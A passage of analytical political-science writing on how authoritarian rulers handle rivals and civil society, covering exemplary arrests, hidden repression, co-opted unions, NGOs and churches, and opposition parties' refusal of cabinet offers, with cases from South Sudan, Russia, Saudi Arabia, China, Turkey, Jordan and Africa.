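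In the other six cases, armed conflict was already under way and had led to the group's exclusion. Statistical studies that treat all exclusion as a cause of war would misread these cases. Because all 15 cases ended in war, they can show how exclusion leads to fighting but not how often. The sample omits excluded groups that stayed peaceful and included groups whose leaders rebelled anyway.

### Salva Kiir and Riek Machar in South Sudan

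South Sudan's government also grew out of a rebel movement, but its two leading figures had spent part of the war on opposite sides. Salva Kiir, the president, is from the Dinka, the country's largest ethnic group. Riek Machar, his deputy at independence in July 2011, is from the Nuer, the second largest. Machar broke away from the main rebel army in 1991, fought against it and rejoined it in 2002.

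In July 2013, Kiir dismissed Machar and the rest of the cabinet after Machar said he would challenge him for the party leadership. That December, Dinka and Nuer soldiers in the presidential guard began fighting each other in Juba, the capital. Kiir accused Machar of attempting a coup, which Machar denied. Government soldiers killed Nuer civilians in the city, Nuer units mutinied elsewhere, and Machar became the leader of a rebellion. The war began five months after the purge, well within the three years in which Roessler found former allies most likely to rebel.

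A peace agreement in August 2015 made Machar first vice-president and let him and Kiir keep their forces for the time being. Machar returned to Juba in April 2016 with more than a thousand fighters, who gave him some protection if Kiir broke the agreement but also put a rival army inside the capital. The two sides fought there in July, and Machar fled. Kiir gave Machar's post to Taban Deng Gai, another Nuer from Machar's movement. The number of posts held by each ethnic group hardly changed, but Machar's supporters had lost their leader's place in government, and the war spread.

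A new agreement in 2018 gave 20 of 35 ministries to Kiir's side, nine to Machar's and the rest to smaller groups. Machar became first vice-president again in February 2020. The two sides also agreed to form a single army but merged only some of their troops, and Machar now lived in a capital that Kiir's forces controlled.

In March 2025 the White Army, a Nuer militia, overran a government base at Nasir, near the Ethiopian border. The government blamed Machar and put him under house arrest. In September 2025 it charged him with murder, treason and crimes against humanity. His party called the charges a political attack. Kiir suspended him from office, and the trial opened in Juba later that month. Machar had too few soldiers in the capital to prevent his arrest, but his forces elsewhere were still armed and again fighting government troops.

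## Punishing prominent people as a warning to others

Kiir arrested Machar to disable a rival who commanded an army. Rulers also arrest prominent people who have no soldiers, partly as exemplary punishment, which means punishing one well-known person severely so that others in a similar position change their behaviour. When it works, this form of selective repression saves effort, because jailing one billionaire is far easier than policing a hundred.

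### How one arrest can deter many

Suppose a business owner is considering funding an opposition party. Doing so is worth 10 to him, and being arrested would be a loss of 100. He believes people as rich as he is are fairly safe and puts the risk of arrest at 5%. His expected loss is therefore 5, so he goes ahead. Then the government jails someone richer and better connected who had funded the same party. The business owner now puts his own risk at 20%, which raises his expected loss to 20, so he stops.

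The victim's rank matters because it affects how safe observers believe they are. A business owner would learn very little about his own safety from the arrest of a student activist, since he never thought students were safe.

The donor also has to hear about the arrest and connect it with politics. If he thinks the victim was an ordinary fraudster, he may tidy up his accounts and keep donating. He must also believe that obedience will protect him. Suppose the government arrests so many rich people that he would run a 15% risk of arrest even if he stayed out of politics. If donating adds only 5 percentage points to that risk, his expected loss is 5 against a gain of 10, so he donates or moves himself and his money abroad. This is the commitment problem again, because the ruler needs people to trust his promise to leave them alone.

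### Khodorkovsky, the Ritz-Carlton and Jack Ma

In October 2003, Russian security officers arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky when his plane stopped to refuel in Siberia. He was the country's richest man, controlled the oil company Yukos and had funded opposition parties. A court convicted him of fraud and tax evasion in 2005. The state broke up Yukos over unpaid taxes, and most of its assets went to the state oil company Rosneft. Khodorkovsky stayed in prison until Putin pardoned him in December 2013.

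After that, other tycoons largely avoided funding parties without the Kremlin's approval. But Putin had already driven two media owners, Vladimir Gusinsky and Boris Berezovsky, out of the country, so some tycoons may have learned the lesson before 2003. Rising oil prices were also making loyalty more profitable. Oil companies began to pay more tax, perhaps because they feared sharing Yukos's fate, but the government was also closing tax loopholes at the time.

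In November 2017, the Saudi authorities under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman detained princes, ministers and business leaders in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel. The government called this a campaign against corruption. It later said it had summoned 381 people, some only as witnesses, and recovered more than 400 billion riyals (about $107 billion) in settlements. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the country's best-known investor, left after nearly three months and publicly supported the crown prince.

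Few Saudi princes or business leaders have openly criticized Mohammed bin Salman since the detentions. But the detentions also took money from potential rivals, and Prince Miteb bin Abdullah lost command of the National Guard, an armed force separate from the army. Princes without money or troops may be quiet because they can no longer do much, whether or not they are afraid. The crown prince does not seem to have relied on fear alone, since in March 2020 the authorities arrested another two senior princes, including his predecessor as crown prince.

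Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai in October 2020. Less than two weeks later, the authorities halted his finance company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history. Ma was never charged with a crime, but he disappeared from public view for about three months, and in April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion).

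Within a year of Ma's speech, the founders of the technology companies Pinduoduo and ByteDance had given up top posts, and Tencent and Alibaba had each pledged 100 billion yuan to social causes. But Beijing was also tightening its rules on monopolies, data and online lending, so these companies would have had reason to please the government even if Ma had never spoken. Regulators also had worries about Ant's lending that were separate from the speech. In February 2025, when the government wanted private companies to invest more, Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders. The invitation may have reassured others that the punishment for a critical speech would end.

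Nobody can observe what the remaining tycoons and princes would have done without these arrests. They are also few and rarely explain their decisions in public. Critics on social media are easier to study because there are many more of them and they leave a dated record of what they said.

### Saudi critics and their followers

Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, used more than 300 million tweets to study what happened after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known online critics between 2010 and 2017. The prisoners included Islamist and Shia clerics, women's rights activists and anti-corruption campaigners. Loujain al-Hathloul, for example, tweeted live as she tried to drive into the country from the United Arab Emirates in November 2014, defying the ban on women driving. The police arrested her at the border, and a hashtag calling for her release spread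 quickly.

Pan and Siegel looked for two kinds of deterrence. In direct deterrence, people who have been in prison hold back because they fear being imprisoned again. In indirect deterrence, which is the purpose of making an example of someone, people who see the punishment hold back because they fear it will happen to them.

They found that imprisonment directly deterred the critics, who tweeted less after their release, criticized the state less and stopped calling for reform. They found no indirect deterrence of others. People who had replied to, mentioned or retweeted the prisoners before the arrests became more critical of the monarchy and the religious authorities afterwards, and called more often for a constitutional monarchy or democracy. Google searches also indicated that the arrests drew attention to the prisoners and their causes.

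The prisoners' followers may have kept calling for reform because they were unknown themselves and concluded that the government only bothers with famous people, such as a cleric with millions of followers. But Pan and Siegel also tracked prominent critics who were similar to the prisoners and still free, and they kept calling for reform too. Anyone who criticizes the Saudi monarchy under their own name probably knows the danger already, so another arrest may not change their estimate of the risk.

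The evidence on direct deterrence comes from a small group. Pan and Siegel identified 49 imprisoned critics, of whom 36 still had active accounts in January 2017 and 25 had been released. Some of the 13 without active accounts may have been the most frightened, in which case the study understates the silencing effect of prison. The released critics may also have promised the authorities to stay quiet.

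The data end in January 2017, before Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince and repression grew harsher. Saudi courts have since given extreme sentences to obscure people as well. In 2023, a court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher with hardly any followers, to death over his posts and videos. Judges later replaced the sentence with 30 years in prison. A case like his could frighten ordinary users in a way that a famous cleric's arrest did not.

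Pan and Siegel think backlash is most likely where repression is public, social movements have few formal organizations, the state cannot finely control what people see online, and a leader's arrest does not make observers feel less safe. Russian tycoons were in a different position from Saudi Twitter users. The state knew who the tycoons were and could take their companies, and each tycoon could see that he resembled Khodorkovsky.

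### Whom Pinochet punished, and how Chileans reacted

Augusto Pinochet's military regime, which ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, gave posts to some former members of Congress and used violence against others, while some went into exile or took private jobs. Esberg and Fresh (2025) traced what happened to every politician who had served in Congress in *The Political Legacy of Politician Trajectories During the Pinochet Regime*. Those on the left were the least likely to return to Congress after the dictatorship.

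A regime can only make an example of people it can catch. Amat (2019), in *Dissident Resilience to Repression*, compared a regime's wanted lists with records of its victims. Members of far-left groups were victims less often than members of more moderate groups that the regime was also hunting. Amat attributes this to the far left's experience of working underground and its division into separate cells, which meant that one captured member could not lead the police to many others. The number of victims from each group is therefore a poor guide to whom a regime most wants to punish. Activists who see disciplined radicals escape while moderates disappear may also organize more secretly instead of giving up.

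Chileans who lived close to the violence became more opposed to Pinochet. In *The Geography of Repression and Opposition to Autocracy*, Bautista, González and colleagues found that counties near military bases suffered more killings and forced disappearances. In the 1988 plebiscite on whether Pinochet should stay in power, which he lost, people in those counties were more likely to register and to vote against him. The bases predated the 1973 coup, and their location was unrelated to earlier voting, so the result is unlikely to come from the regime using more violence in places that already opposed it. Living near a base could have affected people in other ways, though.

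The violence may still have frightened people at the time. The plebiscite came 15 years after the coup, and a secret ballot let people oppose Pinochet without exposing themselves. A warning can suppress open dissent for years while making people more hostile in private, which leaves the ruler vulnerable once there is a safe way to oppose him. *It's All About Timing* (2022) examines protests in Chile between 1982 and 1989 and finds that the states of siege Pinochet declared in 1984 and 1986 affected protest differently, depending on how far the wave of protests had developed.

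### Why rulers hide some repression

Some rulers hide repression that they would publicize if they only wanted to scare people. Brazil's military regime told its torturers to "press hard without leaving marks," and secretly buried its victims or threw their bodies into the sea. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of when a regime hides its repression.

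In their model, activists decide whether to organize a movement. If they do, the regime can grant their demands, repress them openly, or repress them secretly, which takes extra resources. Citizens then decide whether to protest, and a protest can succeed only if activists have organized and the regime has not met their demands. Citizens know a movement exists only if they see the regime respond to it, and they don't know whether its victory would make their lives better or worse.

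Suppose activists organize 100 movements, 60 of which would benefit the public. The regime secretly represses 40 movements, those where hiding the repression is easy enough. It does so regardless of the movements' aims, so 36 beneficial and 24 harmful movements remain. The regime openly represses all the harmful ones, whose demands it finds hardest to grant, and half of the beneficial ones. It gives in to the other half. Then better control of the media makes secrecy easier, and the regime hides its repression in 70 cases instead of 40.

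| Regime's response | Movements when secrecy is expensive | Movements when secrecy is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Represses secretly | 40 | 70 |
| Represses openly | 42 | 21 |
| Grants the demands | 18 | 9 |
| All repression | 82 | 91 |

Visible repression has halved, so a foreign observer might praise the regime for becoming more tolerant, although it now represses more movements than before.

Citizens who see open repression learn that there is a movement to join, which makes protest more attractive, but they also become more suspicious of that movement. In the example, 60% of all movements are beneficial, compared with only 43% (18 of 42) of those that citizens see the regime repress. Titova and colleagues cite survey research that fits this prediction, in which people are less supportive of repressed protesters than of others.

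Secrecy keeps citizens from learning that a movement exists. But if there are also 100 occasions when nobody organizes, a citizen who sees no news can infer a 29% chance that there is a hidden movement (40 of 140). When secrecy is easy, that chance rises to 41% (70 of 170). The more a regime hides, the less citizens can take a lack of news as a sign that nobody is organizing, which limits how much the regime can gain from hiding.

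To see whether regimes substitute one kind of repression for the other, Titova and colleagues compared political killings in Brazil, which a truth commission uncovered decades later, with the share of submitted books that censors openly banned. Between 1964 and 1979, years with more killings tended to have less censorship (a correlation of −0.45). This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just 16 years and banning a novel is not a close substitute for killing an activist.

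They also estimated repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025, using news reports of state violence and monthly polls on approval of the opposition. Visible repression increased, but their index of total repression stayed near its maximum throughout. They interpret this as a sign that the regime had hidden more of its repression in earlier years. However, the index is almost automatically high when opinion is stable. If approval of the opposition fell from 40% to 38% in a month with visible repression on half the days, the index would be 0.98 out of 1. The index also counts activists who never organized because they were afraid, so a high score does not necessarily mean many secret arrests.

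The model leaves out the kind of warning that Khodorkovsky's arrest gave other tycoons. In the model, seeing an arrest changes what citizens believe about the activists, but not how dangerous they think protesting is. The model therefore helps explain why a regime might hide repression from the general public, but it is less useful for explaining why a regime would make a show of punishing a member of the elite.

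A false criminal charge lets a ruler partly hide repression from the public while still warning other politicians. Titova and colleagues count fabricated non-political charges as a form of concealment, because the public can see the arrest but not the real reason for it. Many people may believe that a jailed politician is corrupt, while other politicians understand why he is in prison because they know how selectively prosecutors apply the law.

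### Turkey's jailed mayors

Turkish prosecutors have brought corruption charges against many politicians from the Republican People's Party (CHP), which beat President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party in the local elections of March 2024. According to *Why Oppositions Lose Together and Win Alone* (Şar and Ayan Musil, 2026), the courts and the interior ministry have since removed 22 CHP mayors. The most prominent is Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's strongest potential challenger, who has been in prison since March 2025. He denies the charges, and the government says the courts are independent.

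İmamoğlu's arrest set off mass protests, and the police detained nearly 1,900 people in a little over a week. The CHP organized rallies and boycotts and kept him as its presidential candidate. Arab Center Washington DC's *How to Topple an Autocrat* argues that the government tolerates some opponents and goes after those who could win. If so, opposition politicians can stay safe only by being ineffective. The paper recommends developing popular candidates faster than the government can jail them, but notes that politicians like İmamoğlu are rare.

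The consequences of jailing a rival also depend on a country's foreign ties. Şar and Ayan Musil contrast Turkey with Hungary, where Viktor Orbán did not have his main challenger, Péter Magyar, arrested and lost the election of April 2026. Hungary belongs to the European Union, which could have taken it to court and withheld funds. Turkey is not a member, and European governments need its military cooperation. This difference would explain why Erdoğan could go further than Orbán, though two countries are not enough to prove the point.

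In May 2026 an appeals court, citing irregularities, annulled the 2023 party congress that had elected Özgür Özel as the CHP's leader and reinstated his predecessor, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. Özel's allies collected signatures from 830 delegates for a new congress. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Özel allies deliver signatures in push for new CHP convention*, one ally said that 74 of the party's 81 provincial chairs came to deliver the signatures. Kılıçdaroğlu refused to hold a new leadership election. ABC News' *Deposed Turkish opposition leader forms 'New Party' to challenge Erdogan* (2026) reports that Özel and 90 other legislators then left to found the New Party in July, leaving the CHP with 44 seats. İmamoğlu has joined them, and Agos' *Özel’den iktidar yürüyüşü mesajı* (2026) reports that the party announced at its November convention that seven jailed mayors were joining.

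Two-thirds of the CHP's legislators chose to follow Özel after more than a year of arrests, so the arrests had probably not cowed them. But legislators, unlike mayors, have some immunity from prosecution. The figure also excludes anyone who quietly decided not to run for mayor or donate to the party.

The arrests may remove Erdoğan's strongest rival even if they have frightened nobody. İmamoğlu's main corruption trial began in March 2026 with 414 defendants, 107 of them in custody. By August the court had released about half of those in custody, but not him, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Istanbul court resumes İmamoğlu trial after 40-day recess*. In September another court sentenced him to two years and one month for insulting a former district mayor, although judges had already acquitted him twice in that case. In November he received another sentence of the same length over the 2023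 party congress. Both sentences came with political bans. Al-Monitor's *Turkish court hands new sentence and political ban to jailed Istanbul mayor* (2026) notes that he is also appealing against bans from 2022 and 2025. If the September ban survives appeal, Istanbul's municipal council will elect another mayor, and a ban still in force in 2028 would keep him out of that year's presidential election.

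## Regime-organized associations, unions and churches

Many autocrats keep unions, charities and churches open under official supervision. These organizations have members, meeting places, money and trusted leaders, so they can help the supporters of a jailed or banned politician regroup. But they also run clinics, settle disputes at work and bury the dead, so abolishing them would create problems for the ruler.

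### How registration controls a group

Control usually starts with compulsory registration. A group has to tell officials who its founders are, where it meets and how it is financed, and they can reject it. Officials often recognize only one body in each field, such as a single trade union federation. They approve its leaders and pay some of its costs, so the leaders have good reason to keep them happy. Groups that stay outside risk losing their premises, and their organizers risk prison. *Cooptation and repression of religion in authoritarian regimes* reports that in Uzbekistan unregistered religious groups are illegal and the law limits what religious materials people may keep at home.

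Registration, like the licensing of parties, divides a movement. Some members accept it because they want a building, a school or a quiet life. Others refuse because they think the state has no right to choose their leaders. Those who accept may come to see those who refuse as reckless, and may themselves be seen as collaborators.

Each group that registers also raises the risk of repression for those that don't. Suppose a religious movement has 100 unregistered congregations, the police can raid ten a year, and a raid does 40 units of harm to a congregation. Each congregation then has a 10% risk of a raid each year and an expected loss of 4 units. A congregation willing to lose up to 6 units to stay independent will not register. If 60 others register, the police can concentrate on the remaining 40, whose risk rises to 25% and expected loss to 10 units, so this congregation registers too.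 The process may stop before every congregation has registered, because the last ones outside are the most determined and the most careful to hide.

### Associations that the state creates

A ruler can also set up his own associations. A regime-organized NGO presents itself as independent, but the state created, funds or directs it. *Conceptualizing Government-Organized Non-Governmental Organizations* (Hasmath, Hildebrandt and Hsu, 2019) uses a narrower working definition that requires the government to have had the organization set up and to choose its leaders.

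Regime-organized NGOs provide services cheaply and are less likely than independent groups to challenge the government. The government can take credit for a project that succeeds and blame the NGO for one that fails. These NGOs can also speak as civil society at the United Nations and collect foreign donations. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria spent about $800 million in China before it left in 2013, and about 40% of that went to regime-organized NGOs.

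Hasmath and colleagues argue against dismissing all regime-organized associations as fakes. Azam, one such association in Malaysia, achieved development and environmental goals even though two of its three official objectives served the government. They also argue that an association's current ties to the government matter more than its origins, and they classify associations by both.

| Founder | Strong government ties now | Weak government ties now |
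|---|---|---|
| Government | Beijing NGO Association for International Exchanges | March of Dimes (United States) |
| Private citizens | Amity Foundation (China) | Oxfam |

The March of Dimes began in Franklin Roosevelt's White House as a campaign against polio and later became independent. Some Chinese environmental groups have also become more independent of the agencies that founded them. Organizations also commonly move closer to governments, because governments control permits and money. In China, an organization has generally needed a government sponsor to register. Hasmath and colleagues have no precise measure of how strong organizations' ties to government are, so they can't say how often regime-organized NGOs gain real autonomy.

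### Jordan's registered charities

A ruler may want more associations because registered groups are easier to monitor. In *Civil Society as Social Control* (2000), the political scientist Quintan Wiktorowicz argues that Jordan's government used registration to make collective activity visible to officials. Once activists had formed a legal association, officials knew who they were, where they met and what they were doing. More associations could therefore mean tighter control, although foreign donors tended to see them as progress towards democracy.

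Jordan had 5,108 registered societies in 2016, according to ICNL, a centre that studies the law on non-profit groups. Societies may not have political goals, and they must give the ministry three weeks' notice of a general assembly, which officials may attend. Hivos (2025), a Dutch development organization, adds that the authorities can reject an application without giving a reason, that foreign money needs cabinet approval, and that a minister can dissolve a society without going to court. When Human Rights Watch examined Jordan's rules in 2007, the government had put its own temporary boards in charge of two large organizations, including the Islamic Center Society, the Muslim Brotherhood's main charity.

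Members of Jordan's royal family also run NGOs. *The political limits to nongovernmental organizations in Jordan* (2002), also by Wiktorowicz, describes them as infiltrating and controlling the rest of civil society. In *Barriers to Democracy*, Jamal found that the Palestinian Authority co-opted many associations in the West Bank, and that governments in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco had similar control over theirs.

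Registration helps the state monitor only those who register. Wiktorowicz, in *The Management of Islamic Activism*, compares the Brotherhood with the Salafis, who want to return to what they regard as the practice of the first Muslims. The law favoured moderate Islamists such as the Brotherhood, which built up a network of formal charities. The Salafis relied on friendships and informal meetings, which were much harder for the state to monitor. Some Salafis also object to formal organizations on religious grounds, so the law may not be the only reason they avoided them.

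### Official unions

China has one legal union federation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which has about 300 million members. The next level up in the federation must approve any new workplace union. In 2018, workers at Jasic Technology, a manufacturer in Shenzhen, tried to form a union within the federation on their own initiative and with their own leaders. The company fired the organizers, and the police detained them and dozens of supporters, many of them students.

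Jordan legalized a national teachers' union in 2011 and tolerated it for eight years. In 2019 the union held a four-week strike and won a pay rise. The authorities closed its offices and arrested its board in July 2020, and a court ordered its dissolution that December. Hivos (2026) notes that the state moved against the union after it had coordinated action nationwide.

### Village elders in Chinese local government

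Some of the most influential people in rural China lead lineage groups, which consist of families with a common surname and a known common ancestor. These groups may have no formal organization to register. Their leaders settle disputes, advise on weddings and funerals, and pass on news. The state can use these leaders' influence by bringing them into village government.

Mattingly (2016), in *Elite Capture*, studied how this affects villagers' land. Higher officials decide whether to seize farmland for development, but village officials negotiate the terms and persuade people to comply. Earlier research, notably by Lily Tsai, had found that lineages make officials behave better, because an official who builds a good road earns his relatives' respect. Mattingly accepts this for roads and schools, where the sums are small and the same people deal with each other every year. The average village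 spends about $15,000 a year on such services. A single acre of seized land can bring local governments ten times as much, which may tempt a leader to betray his relatives' trust once and keep the proceeds.

Mattingly compares two villages in eastern Guangdong with similar incomes, schooling and distance from the city. In Peng Village, the lineage's informal leader was also the village chief. In 2009 he and the Communist Party secretary gave about 30 plots of farmland to an entrepreneur. They first won over the heads of the big families, then those of the smaller families, and collected several thousand dollars from nearly every household as a deposit on new apartments. Nobody built the apartments, and the two leaders fled. In Headwater Village, the lineage leaders stayed out of government and village officials had taken no land. Mattingly chose Headwater partly because it had, surprisingly,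 kept its land, so the pair illustrates his theory but doesn't test it.

An experiment tested whether people trust lineage leaders about land. In a city that planned to redevelop dozens of villages, interviewers read residents a statement that the plan "benefits us, we should all support it." They randomly attributed it to a villager, a lineage leader or a village official. Residents were 16 percentage points more likely to have confidence in it when it came from a lineage leader than from an ordinary villager. The lineage leader's 9-point advantage over the official could have been due to chance. The leader was hypothetical and lineages were fairly weak in the area, so a real, respected elder might have had more influence.

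Mattingly then used a 2005 national survey of 408 villages, 392 of which had usable data. His estimates imply these rates of land seizure under the village leaders then in office.

| Type of village | Share with a land seizure |
|---|---|
| No active lineage group | 15% |
| Lineage leaders outside government | 6% |
| Lineage leaders in government | 22% |

The 16-point gap between the last two rows falls to 14 points after Mattingly accounts for wealth, location, township control over elections and other differences. Given the margin of error, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 points. He also checked whether these villages had always been more prone to seizures, and found no difference in the years before the current leaders took office. A growing city might still have attracted developers and drawn lineage leaders into office at the same time.

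Land seizures usually brought villages more jobs and income, but not when lineage leaders were in office. Where land had been seized, villagers had joined a collective petition in 38% of villages with lineage leaders in office, compared with 7% of other villages. The survey did not record what the petitions were about. If they were about the land, a lineage leader can probably get his relatives to consent only once before he loses their trust.

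### China's Protestants

China's government requires Protestants to worship in registered congregations, which the Three-Self Patriotic Movement supervises together with a sister body. The movement was formally established in 1954. Its name refers to the principle that Chinese churches should govern themselves, support themselves and spread the faith without foreign missionaries. Wang Mingdao, a Beijing preacher, already led a church that did all three, but he refused to join the movement, and the police arrested him in 1955. His case suggests that the authorities cared more about eliminating independent churches than about foreign influence.

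Registered churches can legally own buildings and train clergy, but officials have a say in who leads them and what they teach. Unregistered congregations, often called house churches, range from a few neighbours in an apartment to networks with thousands of members. For long periods, local officials left many of them alone.

Zion Church was one of the largest. The pastor Ezra Jin founded it in Beijing in 2007, and the authorities shut its main site in 2018 after the church refused to install surveillance cameras. It continued with small gatherings and online services. In October 2025, police in several cities detained nearly 30 of its pastors and staff, according to ChinaAid's *China lifts bail restrictions on 4 Zion Church members; 8 remain detained* (2026). ChinaAid is a Christian advocacy group in Texas that campaigns for their release.

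The authorities first accused 18 of them of illegally using information networks, a charge aimed at the church's online activity. Eight were still in detention in November 2026, accused of fraud or illegal business operations over the church's finances and religious training. Their supporters argue that prosecutors are treating voluntary offerings as fraud. The case reached court in July 2026, but in October prosecutors asked for further investigation because they lacked evidence, according to the church. On 10 November the authorities lifted bail restrictions on four other members.

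Jin was freed in July. *Pastor freed from prison in China weeks after Trump requested his release* (Tang and Moritsugu, 2026) reports that the US president had raised his case with Xi Jinping in May. Foreign attention helped Jin, the best-known prisoner, but four months later it had not freed his eight colleagues.

### The Catholic Church and the choice of bishops

Catholics believe the pope has the right to appoint bishops, an authority that no government could easily replace. In 1957 China's government set up the Catholic Patriotic Association to run the church independently of Rome, and Pope Pius XII condemned it the following year. Catholics who stayed loyal to him formed an underground church with its own priests and bishops. Many believers doubted the authority of the official church, even though it had the buildings.

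In September 2018 the Holy See, the pope's government, signed a provisional agreement with China on appointing bishops. The two sides have never published the text. They renewed it in 2020 and 2022, and again in October 2024 for four years. *Cardinal Parolin confirms Pope Leo's approval of China bishop appointments* (Limbu, 2026) reports that the Vatican's secretary of state, Pietro Parolin, said in November 2026 that the agreement remained in force. He called it imperfect and said the Vatican should try to improve it.

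In practice, the state-approved church in China selects a candidate and the pope approves him. PCH24.pl's *Biskup z nadania komunistów. Rzym kontynuuje porozumienie z Pekinem* (2026) describes one case, in which the state-approved church chose Andrea Ding Yang for Chongqing in April 2026 and he became bishop there in September with Pope Leo XIV's approval. The pope's veto is limited, however, since the Chinese authorities moved Bishop Shen Bin to Shanghai in April 2023 without the Vatican's consent, and Pope Francis confirmed the appointment three months later.

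The agreement weakened the underground church's main reason for staying apart, because the pope now recognized the official bishops too. In the diocese of Mindong, the Vatican asked the underground bishop, Guo Xijin, to become deputy to a bishop from the official church. He did so, and resigned in 2020. In guidelines from 2019, the Vatican allowed priests to register with the state but asked for respect towards those who refuse on grounds of conscience. Registration has therefore divided even Catholics who accept the pope's authority.

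Antonio Spadaro, a Vatican official, argues in Kathpress' *Jesuit Spadaro zieht positive Bilanz zum China-Abkommen des Vatikans* that religious diplomacy keeps channels open that politics has closed. The Vatican also gained a single set of bishops in communion with the pope, which reduced the risk of a permanent split. Critics question the candidates for bishop, and the Catholic Herald's *China deal under scrutiny as Leo approves bishop for vacant diocese* reports that one new bishop faces questions about his part in persecuting Catholics.

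### Bargains between clergy and local officials

Karrie Koesel did more than two years of field research in China and Russia for her book *Religion and Authoritarianism*. In a summary of the book, Koesel (2015) reports that local officials and religious groups openly trade resources and services, and that they cooperate far more often than people tend to assume. Officials want help with governing, and religious leaders want protection and resources. For example, a temple might pay for an old people's home and get permission to expand in return.

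National rules on religion are often vague, which gives local officials room to make deals with clergy. A congregation may be safe in one city while the police close a similar one elsewhere. The deals are informal, so they depend on the official who made them, and a campaign from the capital can override them. Koesel did her research before Xi's government tightened the rules on religion in 2018, and clergy probably have less to bargain with now. Groups on good terms with officials may also have been more willing to talk to a foreign researcher.

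### How independent groups survive

Zion Church and Jordan's Salafis both survived by doing without a large, visible organization. The police can seal a hall that holds a thousand people, but they would need to find a hundred living rooms to stop the same people from meeting in groups of ten. However, people who meet in small groups know fewer fellow members and find it harder to act together, so the ruler may have removed much of the political threat even if the group survives. Online services reconnect them but also leave records that the police can use.

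Other groups look for a different legal form. Human Rights Watch found that newer NGOs in Jordan were registering as non-profit companies because company law was more lenient. Local leaders can also protect a group by staying out of office, as in Headwater. Mattingly cites Lauren Honig's similar finding that chiefs with power independent of the state protected their people's land.

### When official bodies turn against the state

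An official organization gives its members legal meetings, offices and contact with one another, which they can use against the ruler. Sometimes a single leader defects. In July 2012, Bishop Thaddeus Ma Daqin, whom both Beijing and the pope had approved, announced at his consecration in Shanghai that he would leave the Patriotic Association. The congregation applauded, and the authorities confined him to a seminary.

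Infiltration from below is harder to stop. Spain's dictator Francisco Franco put workers and employers into one official union but let workers elect its shop stewards. The Workers' Commissions, an independent labour movement in which Communists were influential, ran their own candidates and did well in the 1966 elections. The Supreme Court declared the movement illegal in 1967, but its members kept using posts in the official union to organize strikes.

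Workers founded Tunisia's national union federation, the UGTT, under French rule in 1946, and it led a general strike against the government in 1978. President Ben Ali later won over its national leaders, who endorsed his re-election in 2004 and 2009, but many local branches kept their own activists. When protests began in December 2010, these branches opened their offices to demonstrators and pressed the national leaders to act. The leaders then allowed regional general strikes, including one in Tunis on 14 January 2011, the day Ben Ali fled the country.

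## Which opposition parties accept offers, and what acceptance does to them

In 2014, more than 30 Algerian parties backed President Abdelaziz Bouteflika's bid for a fourth term. After he won, he offered several ministries to two parties that had not backed him, the Socialist Forces Front and the Workers' Party, but both refused.

A party can turn against a leader who accepts the regime's offer. In Togo in 2010, Gilchrist Olympio accepted cabinet posts for the main opposition party after a presidential election that his supporters considered rigged. Thousands of party members marched against him, some with signs reading "Down with the Traitors", and the party expelled him.

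### Why activists make a party hard to buy

Buckles explains these refusals with a mathematical model of the opposition leader's choice. Opposition parties have little money, so they depend on unpaid activists to organize protests and campaigns. Activists do this work because they oppose the regime. They help the party survive repression, but they desert a leader who makes a deal with the regime.

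Suppose control of the government is worth 100 a year, and an opposition leader can force the ruler to give up 30 of it by protesting, after costs. In the model, the leader's chance of surviving each year depends on the strength of the activist base. If that strength is 80%, his chance is 80% in a year of protest but only 20% in a year of cooperation. Suppose he also values next year's income at 90% of this year's. Protest is then worth about 107 to him in total, and a deal must pay him about 88 a year to match it, because it will probably end soon. If the strength of the base is only 20%, protest is worth about 37 in total and the deal is likely to last, so about 10 a year is enough.

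How much the regime must offer also depends on whether the party has a second leader who could take over. The last column of the table shows the case where this rival would lose 30 by challenging the leader.

| Strength of activist base | Yearly price of a leader with no rival | Yearly price of a leader with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 4 |
| 50% | 30 | 5 |
| 80% | 88 | More than 100 |
| 90% | More than 100 | More than 100 |

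If an opposition leader would need more than 100 to accept a deal, the ruler cannot win him over even by handing over everything. The leader of a weak party will accept less if he has a rival within the party. The model assumes that activists stay if they have someone else to support, and the rival does not challenge the leader because he does not think a weak party is worth fighting for, so the leader can make a deal safely. In a strong party, the rival does challenge him, which makes the deal too dangerous for the leader.

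In *Internal Opposition Dynamics and Restraints on Authoritarian Control* (2017), Buckles concludes that activists prevent deals above all in parties with a single leader. The middle row of the table shows why. But in his dissertation from the same year, he finds that the parties most likely to refuse have both strong activists and secondary leaders, as in the 80% row. The two Algerian parties do not show which finding is correct. Louisa Hanoune had led the Workers' Party since 1990, while the Socialist Forces Front had a collective leadership.

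The model also helps explain why rulers often give posts to parties that hardly threaten them. Rulers can win over small parties with few activists by offering them less. In Gabon, President Omar Bongo made the leader of a party with 0.8% of the seats in parliament vice-president in 1997.

The model's weakest assumption is that activists dislike any deal that leaves the ruler in power. Some might accept a deal that brought their region a road or freed their friends from prison, and their leader would then settle for a smaller offer.

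### What the data show about refusals

Buckles tested the model on opposition parties in African autocracies from 1990 to 2014. These parties held cabinet posts in 296 of 1,741 yearly records, or 17%. Outsiders rarely see offers, so they usually can't tell whether a party without a post refused one or never received one. He therefore used a statistical method that estimates the ruler's decision to make an offer separately from the party's decision to accept it.

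Parties with a strong organization were about 10% less likely to accept an offer. Secondary leaders made parties without a strong organization about 10% more likely to accept, but made well-organized parties less likely to. A party's size made little difference to whether it got an offer.

These estimates depend on the method's assumptions about offers that nobody observed. The measure of activists is also indirect, because it is based on whether reference books listed a headquarters, telephone number or website for the party. A party with an office and a telephone may still have few people willing to march.

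It is also unclear how much giving opposition parties ministries reduces protest. The dissertation's abstract reports that appointments reduce mobilization, but chance could explain the small difference between parties inside and outside the cabinet. Those inside protested in 11 of 277 yearly records (4%), compared with 76 of 1,370 (5.5%) for those outside.

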